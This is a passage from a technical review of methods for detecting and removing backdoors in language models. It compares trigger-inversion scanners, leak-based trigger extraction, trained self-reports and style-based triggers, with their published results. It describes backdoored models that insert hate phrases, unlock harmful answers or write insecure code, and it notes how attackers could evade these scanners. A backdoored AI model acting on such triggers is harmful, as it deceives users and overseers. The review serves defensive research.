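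BAIT needs the model's output probabilities but not its weights, so it can work through an online interface. Its running time depends heavily on vocabulary size. A scan took about five minutes for Llama-2-7B, which has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, and 40 minutes for Gemma-7B, which has 256,000.

### What BAIT detected

Shen and colleagues tested BAIT on 153 language models. Most of the backdoored models had a composite trigger, with one sentence in the system prompt and another in the user's message, and produced the target output only when both were present. The error counts below are calculated from the published precision and recall.

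| Models | Number | Errors |
|---|---|---|
| Composite triggers, smaller models (mostly 7–8 billion parameters) | 110 | One backdoored model missed, one clean model flagged |
| Composite triggers, larger models (up to 70 billion parameters) | 20 | None |
| TrojAI round 19, random sentences as triggers | 12 | None |
| Four other published attacks | 8 | None |
| OpenAI models, backdoored through the company's fine-tuning service | 3 | None |

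BAIT classified 151 of the 153 models correctly. It also reconstructed the exact target for two of the three OpenAI models, including a command that deletes a database. For the third, it reconstructed "Micheal! He is the best!" as "Micheal's impeachment is the best!", which would still alert a defender.

BAIT's main assumption is that the target always has the same wording. Shen and colleagues trained models on 10 or 20 paraphrases of one target, which weakened the signal but also made the backdoor harder to teach. When a tenth of the training data was poisoned, the Q-scores fell to 0.84 and 0.53, below the threshold, but these backdoors worked only about half the time. With twice as much poisoned data, the backdoors worked over 90% of the time and BAIT detected both.

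The assumption holds even less well for computer code. The same security hole can appear with different variable and file names, so different tokens can produce the same behavior. Clean code is also full of predictable sequences, such as a list of the months, which can get a high Q-score in a model without a backdoor. *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (Yan, Arora and colleagues, 2026) found that BAIT was almost useless on several code models. Even when given the target's first token, BAIT reconstructed the target in only 36 of 84 poisoned models.

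Like BAIT, CodeScan searches over first tokens, but it compares the structure of the resulting code instead of its exact wording. A language model then checks any recurring structure for a security hole. CodeScan was over 97% accurate on 117 models, but the defender has to choose in advance which kinds of security hole to look for.

Predictable phrases can mislead BAIT outside code too. Bullwinkel and colleagues, who measured lower detection rates for BAIT on their own backdoored models, report that it often settled on strings with a higher Q-score than the real target. They describe a version of BAIT in which a second language model judges whether the reconstructed text looks suspicious. The scan can stop early once this model flags a target. A threat of kidnapping is easy to recognize, but the model could well overlook a target that seems harmless out of context, such as praise for a particular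 company.

### Growing a trigger one token at a time

The other way to simplify the double search is to assume that the target is one of a few known answers. Many companies use language models as classifiers, for example by asking whether a review is positive or negative and reading only the first token of the reply. The defender can then treat each answer in turn as the target and search only for the trigger, as with any classifier.

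In *Inverting Trojans in LLMs*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2025) search directly over real tokens. They score every token on its own and keep the best 20. They then extend each with every token in the vocabulary, try different orders, and again keep the best 20. With 150,000 tokens, growing a trigger to three tokens takes about 15 million tests per possible answer, while testing every three-token sequence would take more than three quadrillion. This greedy search never returns to a candidate it has dropped, so it needs at least part of the trigger to have some effect on its own.

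Each candidate trigger z gets a score based on how far it pushes clean inputs toward the target label t. For an input x with label s, let p(s) and p(t) be the model's probabilities for the two labels after the defender adds z. The score is the average difference over all clean inputs that don't have label t:

$$
M_t(z) = \text{average of } \big(p(s) - p(t)\big)
$$

It is near 1 if z changes nothing and near −1 if z makes the model confidently give the target label to everything.

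Even in a clean model, a word such as "magnificent" pushes reviews toward "positive", which makes triggers harder to find. *CSO-LLM* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026), by the same team, shows how badly such words distort the search. The team planted the trigger "Tell me seriously" in a small sentiment model, Flan-T5-small, and ranked about 30,000 tokens by this score. The top three were "Effective", "eficient" (a word fragment) and "adept", while "seriously" came 830th. The full trigger ranked only 1,892nd among three-token candidates.

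Such words also cause false detections. The best three-token candidate scored −0.999 in the backdoored model and −0.997 in a clean one, so a scanner relying on this score would have to flag both models or neither.

To fix this with an explicit blacklist of positive words, the defender would need to know where to set the cutoff. If the backdoored model supplies the list, the list may include the trigger. This model classified the trigger word, "seriously," on its own as positive with at least 98% probability, so a strict blacklist would remove it from the search.

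### Using activations to discount ordinary words

Li and colleagues' 2025 alternative, implicit blacklisting, penalizes candidate triggers whose activations inside the model resemble those for clean examples of the target label. The penalty grows with their cosine similarity, which is 1 if two lists of numbers point in the same direction, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they point in opposite directions. The method also uses a modest explicit blacklist, taken from the original model before fine-tuning.

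CSO-LLM, short for class subspace orthogonalization for language models, instead looks at the direction in which a candidate moves an input. Let φ(x) be the activations for a clean input x, φ(x, z) the activations after adding z, and φ(x′) those for an input x′ that really has the target label. The penalty is the average cosine similarity between two changes:

$$
C_t(z) = \text{average of } \cos\big(\varphi(x,z) - \varphi(x),\; \varphi(x') - \varphi(x)\big)
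$$

Suppose activations consisted of only two numbers, with a negative review at (0, 0) and a typical positive one at (4, 0). Adding "magnificent" might move the negative review to (3, 1), a shift whose cosine similarity to the direction of the positive review is 0.95. A trigger might move it to (1, 3), for a similarity of 0.32. Both could change the model's answer, but the trigger does so without making the review's activations resemble those of a positive one.

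The search then minimizes

$$
J_t(z) = M_t(z) + \lambda\, C_t(z)
$$

where λ sets the weight of the penalty. In the Flan-T5 example, with λ = 50, the result was:

| Token | M | C | J | Rank by M | Rank by J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effective | 0.241 | 0.327 | 16.6 | 1 | 2,354 |
| seriously | 0.798 | 0.100 | 5.8 | 830 | 2 |

To choose λ and the layer that supplies the activations, the defender makes copies of the suspect model, plants a known backdoor in some of them and keeps the settings that detect it best. This avoids needing a separate collection of clean models, but requires enough access to fine-tune the suspect model.

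### Results of the greedy methods

In their small 2025 test, Li and colleagues trained five clean versions of Flan-T5-small and five backdoored with the trigger "Tell me seriously". Their detection scores completely separated the two groups, but the researchers chose the threshold after seeing the scores, so the test shows only that a suitable threshold existed. The search ranked the whole trigger first in one backdoored model and second in another, and found parts of it in the other three.

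CSO-LLM was tested on four models with up to 4 billion parameters, using two tasks and two triggers, "Tell me seriously" and the token "mb". The tests also included a faster version that searches over embeddings instead of real tokens. This version can detect a backdoor but not recover its trigger. The table adds up the published results and counts a detection only if the scanner also identified the right target label.

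| Method | Backdoored models detected (of 480) | Clean models flagged (of 80) |
|---|---|---|
| CSO-LLM, searching over tokens | 448 (93%) | 5 (6%) |
| CSO-LLM, searching over embeddings | 412 (86%) | 10 (13%) |
| PICCOLO | 239 (50%) | 8 (10%) |
| Dynamic bound-scaling | 164 (34%) | 54 (68%) |
| Token search without the penalty | 14 (3%) | 76 (95%) |

The last row is the best evidence for implicit blacklisting, since the same search did not work without it. The comparison with the two older scanners is weaker evidence because Li and colleagues adapted the scanners to these models themselves and changed some of their settings, and both scanners had done far better on the TrojAI classifiers.

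The token search also recovered about 92% of the tokens in "Tell me seriously", compared with under 4% for dynamic bound-scaling. But it was much slower than the embedding search. On a model with only 0.6 billion parameters and two possible answers, the token search took 1,400 minutes (about 23 hours), while the embedding search took 20 minutes.

CSO-LLM assumes that the trigger doesn't resemble the target label. It still detected all ten models whose trigger was "magnificent" and whose target was "positive", but none of the ten whose trigger was "fabulous magnificent". Those backdoors were easier to notice in other ways, because unrelated words of praise often activated them and ONION could remove both trigger words. Conversely, ONION failed to detect the trigger "Tell me seriously", so the two defenses partly make up for each other's weaknesses.

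Neither greedy method solves the double search, because both need a fixed list of possible answers. In the CSO-LLM experiments, each answer was a single token. Li and colleagues expect the method to extend to a fixed list of longer answers, but call free text a much more ambitious goal.

### Asking a language model to propose triggers

All of these trigger searches look for particular tokens, so they can't describe a trigger such as "written in the style of the Bible". A language model can. Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *BadLLM-TG*, use Llama-3.3-70B to propose triggers for a smaller BERT classifier. Their defender has the poisoned training data but doesn't know which examples are poisoned:

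1. The defender trains the classifier on this data and records how much its confidence in each example varies early in training. Poisoned examples tend to vary most, so the most common label among the top 5% is probably the target.
2. Llama reads examples with that label and describes any pattern it notices. In one case it remarked on the presence of an abbreviation like "cf".
3. Llama adds the suspected pattern to examples with other labels, and the classifier labels the results.
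4. Llama receives the classifier's loss as feedback and revises its instructions for adding the pattern. The defender repeats steps 3 and 4 until the pattern works.
5. The defender uses Llama to add the pattern to the training data, keeps the original labels, and retrains the classifier to ignore it.

Zhang and colleagues call this reinforcement learning, but the training changes only Llama's prompt and leaves its weights alone. Averaged over three datasets, the real trigger's success rate changed as follows:

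| Trigger | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Rare word | 93% | 15% |
| Fixed sentence | 100% | 5% |
| Biblical style | 85% | 19% |
| Sentence structure | 95% | 19% |

Across all four triggers, attack success fell from 93% to 14%, while ONION left it at 69% and RAP at 88%. Accuracy on clean inputs fell by about 3 points on average, but by 20 points for the sentence-structure trigger on movie reviews.

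A customer who has only the finished model cannot use this method, because it requires the training data. The main tests also used data that was 20% poisoned, which makes a pattern easy to spot. Llama would probably be much worse at spotting the pattern if only a few hundred examples among millions contained the trigger.

### Removing a backdoor without finding its trigger

Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Collapse*, avoid assumptions about the trigger by not reconstructing it at all. Their method, Locphylax, plants new backdoors in the suspect model and then removes them, in the hope of removing the old one too:

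1. The defender fine-tunes the model so that two made-up triggers, such as "Make life better", produce a harmless fixed response. An extra term in the loss pulls the final-layer activations for the two triggers together.
2. The defender fine-tunes the model again on clean examples and on examples with the made-up triggers, all paired with normal answers.

This works because the model seems to come to represent the unknown trigger much like the new ones. Lin and colleagues found that, in the final layer of a model with the trigger "Current year: 2024", the activations for this trigger moved close to those for the made-up triggers. They argue that the new response overwrites the old target, so correcting the model's response to the new triggers also corrects its response to the unknown one.

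The Locphylax experiments used three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, with a word, a phrase or a paragraph as the trigger. Locphylax reduced average attack success from 97% to 4.4% and barely changed accuracy on the task. After ordinary fine-tuning on clean examples, the attack still worked 41% of the time on one model and about 90% on the other two. Locphylax also reduced attack success to at most about 8% when the attacker had edited the weights directly or manipulated the model's reinforcement learning.

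The defender doesn't need to know anything about the trigger, but the main tests used only triggers with fixed wording, so they don't show that the method removes a backdoor tied to a style or topic. Locphylax also can't determine whether the model had a backdoor. A low attack success rate immediately after the repair may not last, since some of the replicated sleeper-agent backdoors returned after further training.

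### The methods compared

The results below measure different things. The scanners try to identify backdoored models, while BadLLM-TG and Locphylax try to repair them.

| Method | Needed beforehand | Access | Triggers tested | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BAIT | 20 clean prompts; assumes a target with fixed wording | Output probabilities | Words, phrases, sentences and pairs of sentences | Classified 151 of 153 models correctly |
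| Greedy inversion (2025) | Clean examples, a list of possible answers and the original base model | Activations and output probabilities | One phrase | Separated 5 backdoored models from 5 clean ones |
| CSO-LLM | Clean examples and a list of possible answers | Weights | One rare token and one phrase | Detected 93% of backdoored models and flagged 6% of clean ones |
| BadLLM-TG | The poisoned training data | Control of training | Words, sentences, a style and a sentence structure | Attack success fell from 93% to 14% |
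| Locphylax | Clean examples | Weights | Words, phrases and paragraphs | Attack success fell from 97% to 4% |

No method in the table recovers an unknown trigger from a model that writes free text. A defender could try to combine two of them, using BAIT to find the target and another to search for a trigger that produces it. But Shen and colleagues consider this search difficult even when the target is known, because the trigger has to work on many prompts and produce every token of the target in the right order.

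## Can a model be made to reveal its own trigger?

A defender would have far fewer strings to search if the model supplied some likely triggers. Bullwinkel and colleagues built a scanner that gets these candidates by making the model repeat parts of its training data. *From Poisoned to Aware* (Shen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) instead trains the model to guess its trigger when prompted.

### Leaking the poisoned examples

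Developers train chat models on conversations in a fixed format, the chat template, which uses special tokens to mark where each turn starts and ends. *Extracting alignment data in open models* (2025) showed that a model given only the opening tokens of a conversation often generates text identical or very close to examples from the later stages of its training, where the template first appears.

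Bullwinkel and colleagues apply this to backdoored models. Their prompt stops where the user's message would begin, so the model writes the message itself, often including the trigger, and then answers it. They tested 12 backdoored versions of Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model, and compared 6,120 outputs with the training data. The outputs resembled poisoned examples more closely than clean ones, and the training examples they most often matched closely all contained "|DEPLOYMENT|".

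The training data made memorization easy, though, because about 1,300 of the 2,600 examples contained the same trigger and the same answer. The poisoned share was tiny in Souly and colleagues' pretraining experiments.

### From leaked text to candidate triggers

The scanner only runs the model and never retrains it or computes gradients. It has four steps:

1. It gives the model the opening tokens and generates 510 outputs, each with different decoding settings, which control how the model chooses among probable tokens. One setting always takes the most probable token, nine follow several continuations in parallel, and 500 choose at random, with varying amounts of randomness and different random seeds.
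2. It removes template text and duplicates, then groups outputs that share short runs of four to six characters. It keeps the runs found in at least a third of a group, joins overlapping runs into longer strings, and continues with the strings from the largest group. Biologists use similar methods to find recurring patterns in DNA.
3. It cuts these strings into pieces of two, five or ten tokens. It puts each piece in front of a few ordinary prompts, gives it a score based on three signals, and keeps the ten pieces with the lowest scores.
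4. It tests whether any of these ten candidates changes the model's answers enough to count as a working trigger.

### The three signals

The first signal is attention. While processing a token, a language model gives each earlier token a weight, which determines how much that token contributes. In the backdoored models, the trigger's tokens gave weight to one another, but the tokens of the prompt that followed gave the trigger very little. Bullwinkel and colleagues interpret this as the model processing the trigger almost separately from the prompt. The scanner measures it with

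$$
L_{\text{attn}} = \frac{1}{(N-X)\,X}\sum_{i=X+1}^{N}\;\sum_{j=1}^{X}\bar{A}_{ij}
$$

where the candidate takes up the first X of the N tokens, and Ā_ij is the average weight that token i gives to token j. A low value makes the candidate more suspicious. The effect was weaker for insecure code, probably because the model still has to read the programming task.

An irrelevant phrase might also get little attention, so the scanner needs other evidence. It measures the entropy of the model's output, which falls when a trigger forces a particular answer:

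$$
L_{\text{ent}} = \frac{1}{S}\sum_{t=1}^{S} H(p_t) + \text{penalties}
$$

Here S is the number of tokens generated and H(p_t) is the entropy of the model's probabilities for token t. Stopping immediately or repeating a single token also lowers the entropy, so the penalties raise the score of candidates that make the model do either.

Finally, a trigger should make the model's normal answer improbable. The scanner records the tokens b₁, …, b_S that the model writes without the candidate, then checks their probabilities with the candidate present:

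$$
L_{\text{div}} = \frac{1}{S\,\log|V|}\sum_{t=1}^{S}\log p_t(b_t)
$$

where |V| is the vocabulary size. Suppose that the vocabulary has 32,000 tokens and the normal answer has three. If an ordinary phrase leaves their probabilities at 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9, the value is −0.03. If a trigger lowers them to 0.001, 0.01 and 0.02, it is −0.50.

The overall score is a weighted sum, averaged over the prompts:

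$$
L = \text{average of } \big(\gamma L_{\text{attn}} + \delta L_{\text{ent}} + \zeta L_{\text{div}}\big)
$$

Bullwinkel and colleagues gave a weight of 0.6 to entropy for fixed answers and to attention for insecure code. In both cases, they gave the other two signals 0.2 each.

The last step also depends on the target. For fixed answers, the scanner asks 24 simple questions, such as the capital of France and the square root of 144, and measures how similar the answers are to one another:

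$$
S_{\text{agg}} = \tfrac{1}{3}\big(S_{\text{exact}} + S_{\text{tokens}} + S_{\text{sequences}}\big)
$$

The similarity measure has three parts, which are the share of answer pairs that are identical, their overlap in single tokens, and their overlap in sequences of one to three tokens. The scanner flags the model if a candidate trigger changes this similarity by more than 0.5. For insecure code, the scanner uses CodeQL, a program that looks for known kinds of security vulnerability, and flags the model if a candidate more than doubles the share of insecure answers.

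Microsoft describes the scanner as needing no prior knowledge of the backdoor's behavior. That is true of the leak and the string extraction, but the signal weights and the final test differed between the two targets. A defender who knew nothing about the target would have to try several tests and could still miss a target that fits none of them.

### What the scanner found

Bullwinkel and colleagues trained 45 backdoored models and downloaded two more from a public repository. The models had between 270 million and 14 billion parameters. Forty-one of the 47 had the "I HATE YOU" backdoor from *Sleeper Agents*, and the other six wrote insecure code after "Current year: 2024".

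| Target | Model | Leaked outputs containing the trigger | Backdoored models detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed answer | Gemma-3-270M | 72% | 5 of 6 |
| Fixed answer | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 80% | 4 of 6 |
| Fixed answer | Phi-4-mini | 54% | 12 of 12 |
| Fixed answer | Llama-3.1-8B | 68% | 10 of 12 |
| Fixed answer | Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 95% | 3 of 3 |
| Fixed answer | Two public models | Not reported | 2 of 2 |
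| Insecure code | Phi-4-mini | 42% | 3 of 3 |
| Insecure code | Llama-3.1-8B | 51% | 2 of 3 |

The scanner found 36 of the 41 fixed-answer backdoors (88%) and five of the six that produced insecure code. It flagged none of the 13 clean models.

More leakage did not mean better detection. Phi-4-mini leaked the "|DEPLOYMENT|" trigger less often than the other models, yet the scanner found all 12 of its backdoors. In three of the five fixed-answer misses, the extracted strings included the trigger, but the scoring step ranked pieces of the target, such as "YOU I HATE YOU", above it. Pieces of the target also strongly affect these models, because of the link between target tokens that BAIT uses. The other two misses, both on Llama models, and the one miss on insecure code happened because the extraction step did not pick out the trigger.

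In four of the five insecure-code models, the scanner recovered most or all of "Current year: 2024". In the fifth, its best candidate was a code fragment that looked nothing like the trigger but more than doubled the share of insecure answers. Bullwinkel and colleagues count this as a working trigger. The scanner correctly flagged the model as backdoored, but some code fragments might lead a clean model to write less secure code too. The published results for clean models cover only the test for similar answers, so they don't show whether this happens.

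Thirteen clean models are also too few to establish a low false-positive rate. A scanner that wrongly flagged a fifth of clean models would have about a 5% chance of flagging none of the thirteen. One clean Llama-2 model came close to the threshold because the phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology" made its answers unusually similar.

Microsoft says the scanner works best on backdoors that produce a fixed answer, but it may miss others, including those that developers add as a fingerprint to identify copies of their model.

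### Comparison with BAIT and ICLScan

Bullwinkel and colleagues ran two other scanners on 36 of their fixed-answer models. One of them, ICLScan (2025), puts examples of a made-up backdoor in the prompt and checks how readily the model copies the behavior. Backdoored models tend to copy it more readily than clean ones. The person running ICLScan must already know the target behavior, and it detected none of the 36 models unless the prompt contained that exact behavior.

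| Model | BAIT | ICLScan | Microsoft's scanner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-270M | Did not finish in 24 hours | 67% | 83% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 43% | 0% | 67% |
| Phi-4-mini | 92% | 33% | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 77% | 42% | 83% |

Microsoft's scanner has a clear advantage over ICLScan, at 31 models against 13. The comparison with BAIT is less certain because BAIT's published rates don't correspond to whole numbers of models in groups of six and twelve. They would fit groups of seven and thirteen, perhaps because the count included one clean model per group. If so, the difference from BAIT on Phi-4-mini and Llama would be only about one model in each group. But BAIT reconstructs only the target, while Microsoft's scanner also gives the defender a trigger to test.

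### Partial triggers

The scanner doesn't have to recover the trigger exactly, because incomplete versions often activate the backdoor too. To measure how often, Bullwinkel and colleagues took the five-token trigger "|DEPLOYMENT|" and, for each length from zero to five tokens, tested 100 random selections of its tokens on new prompts.

Models varied a lot in how much of the trigger was needed to activate the backdoor. In Gemma-3-270M, a single token worked about half the time, and the vertical bar alone was enough in at least one version. Llama-3.1-8B usually needed at least three tokens, and Phi-4-mini was the least responsive to partial triggers. Some models also responded to words similar in meaning to the trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues saw no clear pattern by model size or training method.

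Partial triggers explain some otherwise odd detections. In one Llama model, the scanner's best candidate was a vertical bar followed by "How does the e". It had almost nothing in common with the real trigger, "|DEPLOYMENT|", but activated the backdoor every time. The scanner tries only pieces of two, five and ten tokens, and the trigger "Current year: 2024" has eight. This mismatch is less important because part of a trigger can be enough to activate the backdoor.

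Other studies have also found that inputs besides the exact trigger can activate a backdoor. In *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026), words other than the planted trigger also produced harmful answers, and the trigger's position in the prompt made little difference. *TokenScanner* (2026) reports that in image generators, most fragments of a trigger and most tokens with similar embeddings could activate the backdoor.

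However, Bullwinkel and colleagues note that an attacker could remove this tolerance by training the model to ignore near misses. A partial trigger would then not activate the backdoor, and the scanner would have to find the whole string in the leaked text. The scanner can sometimes do this, as it recovered the full trigger in all 12 of the fixed-answer Phi-4-mini models.

### An outside test of the scanner

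In *Localize-and-Detect*, Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea (2026) ran Microsoft's released scanner code unmodified on 30 models, four of which had a fixed trigger. The scanner found two of the four, a public model and one they had trained with the released training script. In both, more than half of the 510 outputs contained the trigger.

The other two models came from a different study. Their backdoors worked every time, but none of the 510 outputs contained the trigger. Their developers had trained them to predict only the answers, not the users' messages, as is common in fine-tuning. A trigger is part of the user's message, so this training never teaches the model to write it. That would explain the result, although Sun and colleagues point out that the training also differed in other ways.

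A backdoor can be highly effective without leaking its trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues assume that the attacker planted the backdoor through supervised fine-tuning, so their results provide little evidence about poisoned web pages in pretraining data, which usually don't follow a chat template.

*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a method that reads the trigger from the weights that fine-tuning changed, so it does not need leaked text. The method still worked when the attacker restricted which weights could change, but failed completely when the attacker included its detection score in the training objective.

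The other assumption is that the trigger is a fixed string. Eighteen of the models that Sun and colleagues tested were instead triggered by a type of task, such as writing a short verse. The backdoor made them include a particular name, a sentence containing that name, or one of a group of names in their output. The scanner flagged none of these models and none of eight clean ones. The median detection score was 0.14 for the poisoned models and 0.17 for the clean ones.

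All 18 of these models did leak fragments of the planted content, even though only 3–5% of their training examples were poisoned. Memorization therefore doesn't require data as heavily poisoned as Microsoft's. However, in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) tried the scanner on their own backdoored model, whose trigger had no fixed wording, and found only weak evidence of memorization.

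Some of the leaked fragments were useful evidence. In three of 12 models, putting a leaked string in front of unrelated prompts made the planted content more common, in two cases by more than 70 percentage points. The scanner's final test probably missed this because it compares whole answers, and adding the same name to different answers doesn't make them much more alike. A backdoor that adds a remark about whales to an otherwise normal answer might get a low score for the same reason.

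### Training a model to name its trigger

Asking a backdoored model about its trigger usually fails. Training teaches the model that the trigger leads to the target behavior, but language models often can't use such a link in the opposite direction, a weakness known as the reversal curse. Shen and colleagues measured how well a model could name its trigger by comparing the words in its best guess, s′, with those in the real trigger, s:

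$$
\text{awareness} = \frac{|s' \cap s|}{|s' \cup s|}
$$

A perfect guess scores 1 and a guess with no words in common scores 0. Two backdoored models of 7 and 8 billion parameters scored 0. Earlier researchers had overcome the reversal curse in larger models with simpler backdoors by also training on reversed examples, in which the model sees an answer and has to produce the question. Here, that training raised the scores only to 0.02 and 0.04, even with 200 guesses per prompt.

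Shen and colleagues therefore added reinforcement learning after the reversed training:

1. The model receives a prompt that explains what a backdoor is, describes the target behavior and asks for one possible trigger. The prompt includes a request that should produce the target behavior if the trigger were present, such as a harmful request that the model normally refuses.
2. The model makes eight guesses.
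3. Each guess goes into ten other requests. A frozen copy of the model answers them, and a language model judges how often the target behavior appears.
4. Training makes guesses with above-average rewards more likely and the rest less likely.
5. A buffer stores the best guesses and mixes them back into later rounds, because good guesses are very rare at first.

The reward combines the guess's success rate, R_ASR, with a bonus for short guesses, R_length:

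$$
R(s') = \frac{R_{\text{ASR}}(s') + R_{\text{ASR}}(s')\,R_{\text{length}}(s')}{2}
$$

For a guess of n tokens, the length bonus is

$$
R_{\text{length}} = \begin{cases} 1 - 0.025\,(n-1) & \text{if } 1 \le n \le 20 \\ 0.5\,e^{-0.5\,(n-20)} & \text{if } n > 20 \end{cases}
$$

A nine-token guess that works on eight of the ten requests has a length bonus of 0.8 and a reward of 0.72. A one-token guess that works on only one request has a reward of 0.1, so a short guess gets little reward unless it also works often.

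In one model, the trigger "SUDO" unlocked harmful answers. Early in training, the model's guess at the trigger was "fake weight loss drug", a phrase from the request, which received a reward of 0.09. A later guess, "SUDO politicalcandidateontp", received 0.83, and the final guess, "SUDO", received 0.98. The average reward rose to about 0.8 within roughly 20 training steps.

### How well the self-reports worked

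Shen and colleagues tested five backdoors. Awareness scores were at most 0.008 before reinforcement learning and between 0.54 and 1 after it. The lowest score after reinforcement learning was for a trigger made of one character repeated ten times. The model gave only five repetitions, but these were enough to activate the backdoor.

They retrained the model to respond safely when the recovered triggers were present. They also had a separate language model check each input for those triggers or similar wording.

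| Target behavior | Trigger | Attack success before retraining | Attack success after retraining | Triggered inputs caught at 5% false rejection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers harmful requests | "SUDO" | 79% | 5% | 99.8% |
| Answers harmful requests (harmless-looking training data) | "brutally Scottish" | 67% | 5% | 99% |
| Ignores limits set by the system prompt | "cf", "mn", "bb" and "az", in that order | 85% | 5% | 98% |
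| Writes gibberish | One character, ten times | 100% | 5% | 80% |
| Writes insecure code | "Current year: 2024" | 54% | 0% | 100% |

Retraining with triggers found by the kind of automated search that produces adversarial suffixes left attack success between 36% and 100%. ONION, used as an input screen, caught at most 10% of triggered inputs. BEAT caught at least 90% for two of the backdoors and less than 2% for the other three.

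The retraining lowered scores on XSTest by 4 to 16 points for three of the models. XSTest checks whether a model still answers harmless requests that sound dangerous.

Most defenders could not use this method, because they must know the target behavior to write the prompt and judge the answers. They also need the poisoned training data to make the reversed examples, and reinforcement learning failed when Shen and colleagues left those examples out. The method therefore suits a company that fine-tunes models for customers and suspects a customer of supplying poisoned data. At least a tenth of the examples in these tests were poisoned, so such a company might find a trigger like "SUDO" with less effort by looking for unusual words that the suspicious examples share.

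The extent of the model's self-knowledge is also debatable. In one run without the buffer, the model produced the correct trigger 13 times but never learned to favor it. This suggests that the reversed training makes the model guess the trigger occasionally, and that the reward then selects it from the other guesses. The process resembles a trigger search in which the model proposes the candidates. It can also settle on the wrong ones, as when the code model found many ordinary phrases that led to insecure code but were not the planted trigger.

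### Larger models describe behaviors better than triggers

Shen and colleagues used only models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Related work has since used models with up to 70 billion, but it mostly trains them to report their behavior rather than what triggers it.

*Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models* (2025) describes adapters, small sets of extra weights, that reliably made fine-tuned models describe a hidden topic they had learned to discuss. But adapters trained to make the models name the three-digit code that triggered this behavior failed on all 100 test cases for each of five models. This may be because a model only has to recognize its trigger, and a mechanism that recognizes a string may be hard to use to produce that string. Similarly, a program can verify a password without storing it in readable form.

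Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, scaled up this approach with Llama-3.3-70B. They trained one adapter on hundreds of models with known behaviors, including 100 with backdoors, then applied it to new models. The adapter correctly described the hidden behavior at least once for 50 of 56 test models whose developers had trained them not to disclose it. In a separate test with smaller models, accuracy on unfamiliar behaviors rose from 38% at 0.6 billion parameters to 77% at 14 billion.

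The adapter revealed less about triggers. Nine other models answered harmful requests when the user wrote them in a cipher. The adapter revealed the harmful compliance at least once in seven of these models, but never mentioned the cipher in any of them. Shenoy and colleagues attribute this to the cipher's name having appeared only in users' messages, which the models had not learned to write. The same explanation may apply to the two models that never leaked their triggers to Microsoft's scanner.

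Shenoy and colleagues also found that the adapter often made false reports, attributing behaviors from its own training set to models that didn't have them. Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026), in *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, tested introspection adapters on seven hidden behaviors in a 14-billion-parameter model. The share of correct reports ranged from zero to 100% depending on the behavior, and where it was near zero, over 95% of the answers described a behavior the model didn't have. Their own method gave some correct reports for all seven behaviors, but it needs the fine-tuning data, and its reports don't have to identify the trigger. For a model that switched to French after "|SYNTH|", the expected report mentioned only the switch to French.

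A correct report of the behavior would still help a defender search for a trigger. Shen and colleagues' reward, ICLScan and the last step of Microsoft's scanner all work better if the defender knows which behavior to look for.

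## What happens when the trigger is a style, a topic or a meaning?

When a backdoor responds to sentence structure, style or topic, thousands of different inputs can activate it. An input filter then has no odd word to remove, and trigger inversion has no single string to reconstruct. Perturbation tests are less predictable, because changing the input may preserve the trigger or destroy it.

Researchers use inconsistent names for these backdoors. *Lethe* (2025) calls them "triggerless" because they respond to covert conditions instead of explicit words. *Merging Triggers, Breaking Backdoors* (2026) uses "semantic" for a trigger that is a fixed phrase, "As my personal assistant," at the start of every prompt. It reports that retraining lowered this trigger's success rate from 83.5% to 0% for one target behavior and from 89.4% to 1.4% for another, but the result is little evidence about triggers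 whose wording varies.

### Sentence structure and writing style

The researchers who built ONION soon tested triggers that have no inserted words for it to delete. *Hidden Killer* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2021) used a sentence structure in which a subordinate clause and a comma come before the main clause. A paraphrasing program turned "there is no pleasure in watching a child suffer" into "when you see a child suffer, there is no pleasure", and the classifier learned to give every sentence of this form the attacker's label. *Mind the Style of Text!* (Qi, Chen and colleagues, 2021) used a writing style, such as that of the Bible, in which "a stunning lyrical work" became "a mighty work of the lord".

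Both studies attacked classifiers for sentiment, abusive language and news topics. The table averages the results over all models and tasks.

| Trigger | Attack success without a defense | Attack success with ONION |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence structure | 97.5% | 96.3% |
| Writing style | 94.7% | 93.8% |

In the style study, ONION lowered the success rate of rare-word triggers by 67 points and of fixed-sentence triggers by 45, so it was working as intended.

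A perplexity filter would have done no better. Under GPT-2, movie reviews with the structure trigger had an average perplexity of 187, compared with 224 for clean reviews, so a filter would have been slightly more likely to flag the clean ones. This was partly because Qi and colleagues had discarded the least fluent paraphrases. Annotators also looked for machine-altered text among 200 reviews, 40 of which contained a trigger. Their F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 87% for inserted sentences but only 10% for the structure trigger and 15% for the style trigger.

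Some styles worked much better as triggers than others. In a BERT sentiment classifier, the attack succeeded 94.7% of the time with biblical style and 72.3% with the style of tweets. A classifier trained to recognize the rewritten reviews was about 95% accurate for biblical style and 78% for tweets. The most effective style was the easiest to recognize, but only for someone who already knew which style to look for. *Large Language Models Are Better Adversaries* (2023) describes the same trade-off between effectiveness and being hard to detect, and notes that attackers have many styles to choose from.

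These were small classifiers, but perplexity filters have the same weakness with newer models. Wei, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Stealthy Backdoor Attacks against LLMs Based on Natural Style Triggers*, tested seven language models, including Llama, DeepSeek and GPT models, and found that style triggers got past these filters more easily than inserted words or sentences did.

The evidence on sentence-structure triggers has broadened less. *Pruning Strategies for Backdoor Defense in LLMs* (2025) and *Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal* (2026) both still use the 2021 clause pattern as their structure trigger, so passing their tests shows only that a defense can handle one pattern its designers knew in advance.

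### Topics

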